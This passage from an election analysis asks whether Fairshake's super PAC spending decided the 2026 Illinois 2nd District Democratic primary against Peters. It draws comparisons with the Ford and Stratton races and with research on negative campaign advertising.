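The December poll is more useful for understanding why Miller won. Only about one in four voters knew who she was, but 24 percent viewed her favorably and 3 percent unfavorably. More than eight in ten knew Jackson, and opinion of him was almost evenly split. Miller's pollster concluded that she could win "with the right resources to introduce her". She didn't seem to have those resources at the time. Capitol Fax pointed out that she had reported just $150,000 in cash at the end of September. Affordable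 Chicago Now! supplied the resources from February on.

### The votes Peters needed

Peters finished third, behind Miller and Jackson. If he had won every vote that went to the seven candidates below him, he would have finished with 25,941, ahead of Jackson but still 8,093 behind Miller. To win, he would also have needed to take votes from Miller or Jackson, or bring out thousands of new voters.

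To win with the same turnout, Peters would have needed at least 12,459 people to switch to him, about 11,100 from Miller and 1,400 from Jackson. That is almost 15 percent of everyone who voted, and more people than voted for him. Fairshake could have decided the nomination only if its four mailings and one ad campaign drove roughly that many voters away from him in about three weeks, most of them to Miller.

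The attack more plausibly reduced Peters's total by a few thousand votes, and he would probably have finished third without it. He was 13,831 votes behind Jackson, so even doubling his total would not have put him second unless many of the extra votes came from Jackson's supporters.

Fairshake accounted for about 11 percent of the $7.1 million in outside spending on the race. Without that money, outside groups would still have spent almost $13 helping Miller and Jackson for every dollar they spent helping Peters.

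Peters had $188,509 in the bank on February 25, less than a third of what Fairshake spent on its media buy against him. David Weigel told Illinois Public Media that candidates without an established reputation are especially vulnerable in this position, because the first thing voters hear about them is hard to undo. Fairshake's ad may have been the first thing many people outside Chicago heard about Peters.

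Yumeka Brown raised less than a tenth as much as Peters but finished only 1,956 votes behind him. No outside group attacked her. Peters's money seems to have helped him very little, perhaps because voters in the district did not want what he was offering, or perhaps because Fairshake's attack canceled out much of his advertising. The vote totals are consistent with either explanation.

Other things changed during the same weeks. The Rev. Jesse Jackson died, and memorial services attended by former presidents brought his son national attention. Sheridan and colleagues reported that few of the younger Jackson's opponents attacked him directly after that. Miller's campaign concentrated on older Black women, who her campaign manager, Delmarie Cobb, said vote "in record numbers". Peters's address, a few blocks outside the district, may also have put off some voters. Miller, a lifelong resident,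 told voters that a candidate couldn't just "pop in and out".

### Why Ford and Stratton won

Fairshake spent much more against its other two Illinois targets, and both won their primaries. It spent about $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in the 7th District and $10 million against Stratton in the Senate race.

Fairshake spent more in total against Stratton than against Peters, but she was running statewide. About 1.26 million people voted in the Democratic Senate primary, so Fairshake spent about $8 against Stratton for each vote cast, compared with almost $10 against Peters. A typical voter in the 2nd District may have seen as much advertising against Peters as a typical Illinois Democrat saw against Stratton.

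Stratton's support grew while Fairshake was attacking her. *Stratton Pulls Ahead of Krishnamoorthi in Democratic Primary for U.S. Senate* (Williams, 2026) shows her rising from 23 percent in early February to 33 percent at the start of March. Another poll by the same firm, Public Policy Polling (2026), had her at 32 percent a week before the vote. The firm was polling for a group that supported Stratton, and its two memos give different late-February figures for Raja Krishnamoorthi, 29 and 34 percent. But she won by almost eight points, so the general trend is believable.

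Unlike Peters, Stratton had Governor JB Pritzker's help. He campaigned with her and gave a super PAC supporting her more than ten times what all the outside groups spent supporting Peters. His help probably mattered more than her early name recognition, which was only 42 percent in a December poll for the same pro-Stratton group, published by Capitol Fax. Miller also began the year unfamiliar to most voters and had allies with enough money to introduce her.

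Ford's race is the better comparison with Peters's. Both men were state legislators running for open House seats in districts of about the same population, and Fairshake spent three times as much against Ford as against Peters. Brown of the Associated Press counted at least four other groups also attacking Ford or helping his opponents. Ford still beat Melissa Conyears-Ervin, the Chicago city treasurer, according to *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026), a review of the results by the lobbying firm Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies.

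Ford was better placed than Peters to survive an attack. His constituents had kept him in office after the bank fraud case against him collapsed, so many of them would have known the story before Fairshake repeated it. Weigel also thought Ford benefited from voters' hostility to AIPAC, which backed one of his opponents. Peters also criticized Miller over AIPAC's support, but he lost.

The 13-candidate field in the 7th District also split differently. In the Chicago part of the district, Conyears-Ervin led Ford by only 124 votes, with each just under 24 percent. Suburban votes put Ford ahead. A candidate with a loyal base can win a race like that even if heavy advertising turns most other voters against him.

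The 2nd District had almost as many candidates as the 7th, but 69 percent of its voters chose Miller or Jackson. Even if Peters had taken votes from those two in the most efficient way, he would have needed at least 27 percent to win, and he had no base of that size. His 12.4 percent would not have won the 7th District either.

Ford, a legislator running in the same city on the same day, won despite a larger Fairshake campaign against him. The smaller campaign may still have affected Peters, who was less familiar to his voters and had a stronger opponent.

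### Research on negative advertising

In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined the results of 111 studies and found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning wins votes. People remembered attacks well and tended to think less of the target, but they also thought less of the attacker.

That drawback hardly applies to Fairshake, which was not on the ballot. *Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) found that candidates suffer less of a backlash when an outside group makes the attack for them, probably because many voters do not connect the group with the candidate. Miller and Jackson could benefit from Fairshake's ads without looking negative. Cobb credited Miller's win to her decision to "stay positive".

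Advertising is also more likely to change votes in a primary. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018) examined 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the persuasive effect in general elections was zero, because most voters already know which party they prefer. It found effects in primaries, where party labels give voters no guidance.

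These effects can fade quickly. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Texas governor's re-election campaign that randomized where and when its ads ran. The ads moved voters strongly, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. They were the governor's own ads, so the effect of an attack might last longer. If attacks fade at a similar rate, Fairshake's early mailings would have mattered less by March 17 than anything still running in the final days.

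In a race with several candidates, the votes that the target of an attack loses can go to any of the others. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) describes an experiment during an Italian mayoral election in which one candidate's attack on another mainly helped a third, who had stayed out of the fight. This was not a problem for Fairshake, since either of Peters's main rivals suited it.

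None of these studies tested a super PAC's attack on a little-known candidate in a House primary. They make it plausible that Fairshake reduced Peters's vote share by a few percentage points, but they offer little reason to think it swayed 15 percent of the electorate.

### "Mostly lost"

The day after the primary, the Associated Press wrote in a headline that the AI and crypto industries had "mostly lost" in Illinois. That is a fair description of Fairshake's results. Two of its three targets won, and nearly all its direct spending went against those two, according to Legis1's figures. The crypto network also spent millions supporting Stratton's main rivals, Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly, who both lost.

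The New Republic's count was slightly more favorable to the crypto groups, reporting that they lost two of the four races in which they spent millions. That count covers the whole network, including money spent to support candidates. The 2nd District counts as a win in both tallies because Fairshake wanted Peters to lose and he did.

Counts of a group's wins include results that would have happened anyway. Fairshake got the result it wanted in the 2nd District, but other groups spent more than five times as much promoting Miller, and their money is a more likely reason for her 28-point lead over Peters.

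Outside money is more likely to have changed the result in the 8th District, where Weigel said all of these industry and AIPAC-linked groups wanted Melissa Bean to win. She beat the progressive Junaid Ahmed by 3,325 votes, 31.6 percent to 26.9, according to Shaw Local's *DuPage and suburban Cook county's official March 2026 primary election results* (2026). If 1,663 of Bean's voters had chosen Ahmed instead, he would have won.
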